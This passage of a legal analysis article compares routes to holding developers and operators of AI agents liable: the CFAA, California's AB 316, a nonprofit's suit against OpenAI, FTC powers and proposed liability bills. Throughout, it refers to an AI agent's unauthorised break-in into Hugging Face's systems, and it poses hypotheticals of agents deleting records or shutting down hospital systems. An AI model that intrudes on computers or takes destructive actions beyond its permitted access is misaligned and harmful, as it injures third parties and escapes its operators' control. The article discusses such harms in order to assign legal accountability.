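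However, courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A patient injured when an agent shuts down a hospital's systems has a familiar negligence claim, but a supplier that spends $60,000 restoring deleted records may have to argue that data is property, or that the furniture maker owed it a special duty. The CFAA avoids this argument because it expressly covers such costs. A prosecutor could also use the operator provision when the victim doesn't want to sue, as Hugging Face apparently doesn't.

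### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to such claims. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) and EPIC's *California tech legislation roundup*. The law was in force before the Hugging Face intrusion.

JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects AB 316 to cases like Air Canada's. After the airline's customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. AB 316 prevents defendants in California from making a similar argument.

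AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so nobody has to decide who counts as the operator. It covers every kind of harm, not only hacking. But it does not create a claim, so a victim must sue under another law, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was partly to blame. The operator provision would create a new basis for liability and would apply nationwide and in criminal cases.

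### The LASST suit

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Dickinson Wright quotes LASST's position that OpenAI can't escape the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

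California's computer-crime law has some advantages over the CFAA for a plaintiff. Its main offences require the defendant to have accessed a computer without permission "knowingly" rather than "intentionally". It has no $5,000 loss threshold, and a court can order a losing defendant to pay the victim's legal fees. LASST also did not have to wait for Congress to act.

LASST may still lose. Knowing access is easier to prove than intentional access, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in when the break-in began. The computer-crime law also lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue, and only if they suffered damage or loss. LASST could have trouble with this part of its case if it owned none of the computers or data involved. Under the operator provision, a plaintiff could rely on OpenAI's decisions before the test, though a nonprofit that had lost nothing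 would probably still have no claim.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Ohm and Rieke both suggested that the FTC could use this power against AI companies. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended the injury or knew of the risk.

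Because of the word "likely", the FTC could act after a near miss that the operator provision might not reach. It could also order a company to adopt a security programme and let outsiders check it for years, which would do more to prevent another incident than a single fine.

Some of the experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the agency could fine AI companies for such hacks. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. Its role is also to protect consumers, and a break-in that affects only another large company doesn't fit that role well. The agency can't send anyone to prison, or do much about a student running an agent from a laptop. The operator provision could apply in all of these cases if the operator was reckless.

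### Proposals for new civil claims

Congress could also make civil suits easier without creating a crime. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims for the harm those systems cause, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties would presumably include companies like Hugging Face, which had not bought anything from OpenAI.

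Ohm suggested amending the CFAA so that consumers could sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack. For serious physical injuries and deaths he recommended strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. If an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room and a patient died, the family could recover damages without proving that the company knew of the risk, so the company would gain nothing by avoiding that knowledge.

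Strict liability would be a heavy burden on a small operator that had done everything right, and Axios describes the choice between it and a duty to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute. Strict liability is easier to defend when the operator has to pay compensation than when somebody might go to prison. Ohm thinks criminal law has a place as well, and it could be combined with strict civil liability. An operator whose agent killed a patient would then have to compensate the family, but prosecutors could charge the operator only if someone there had known of the danger and run the agent anyway.
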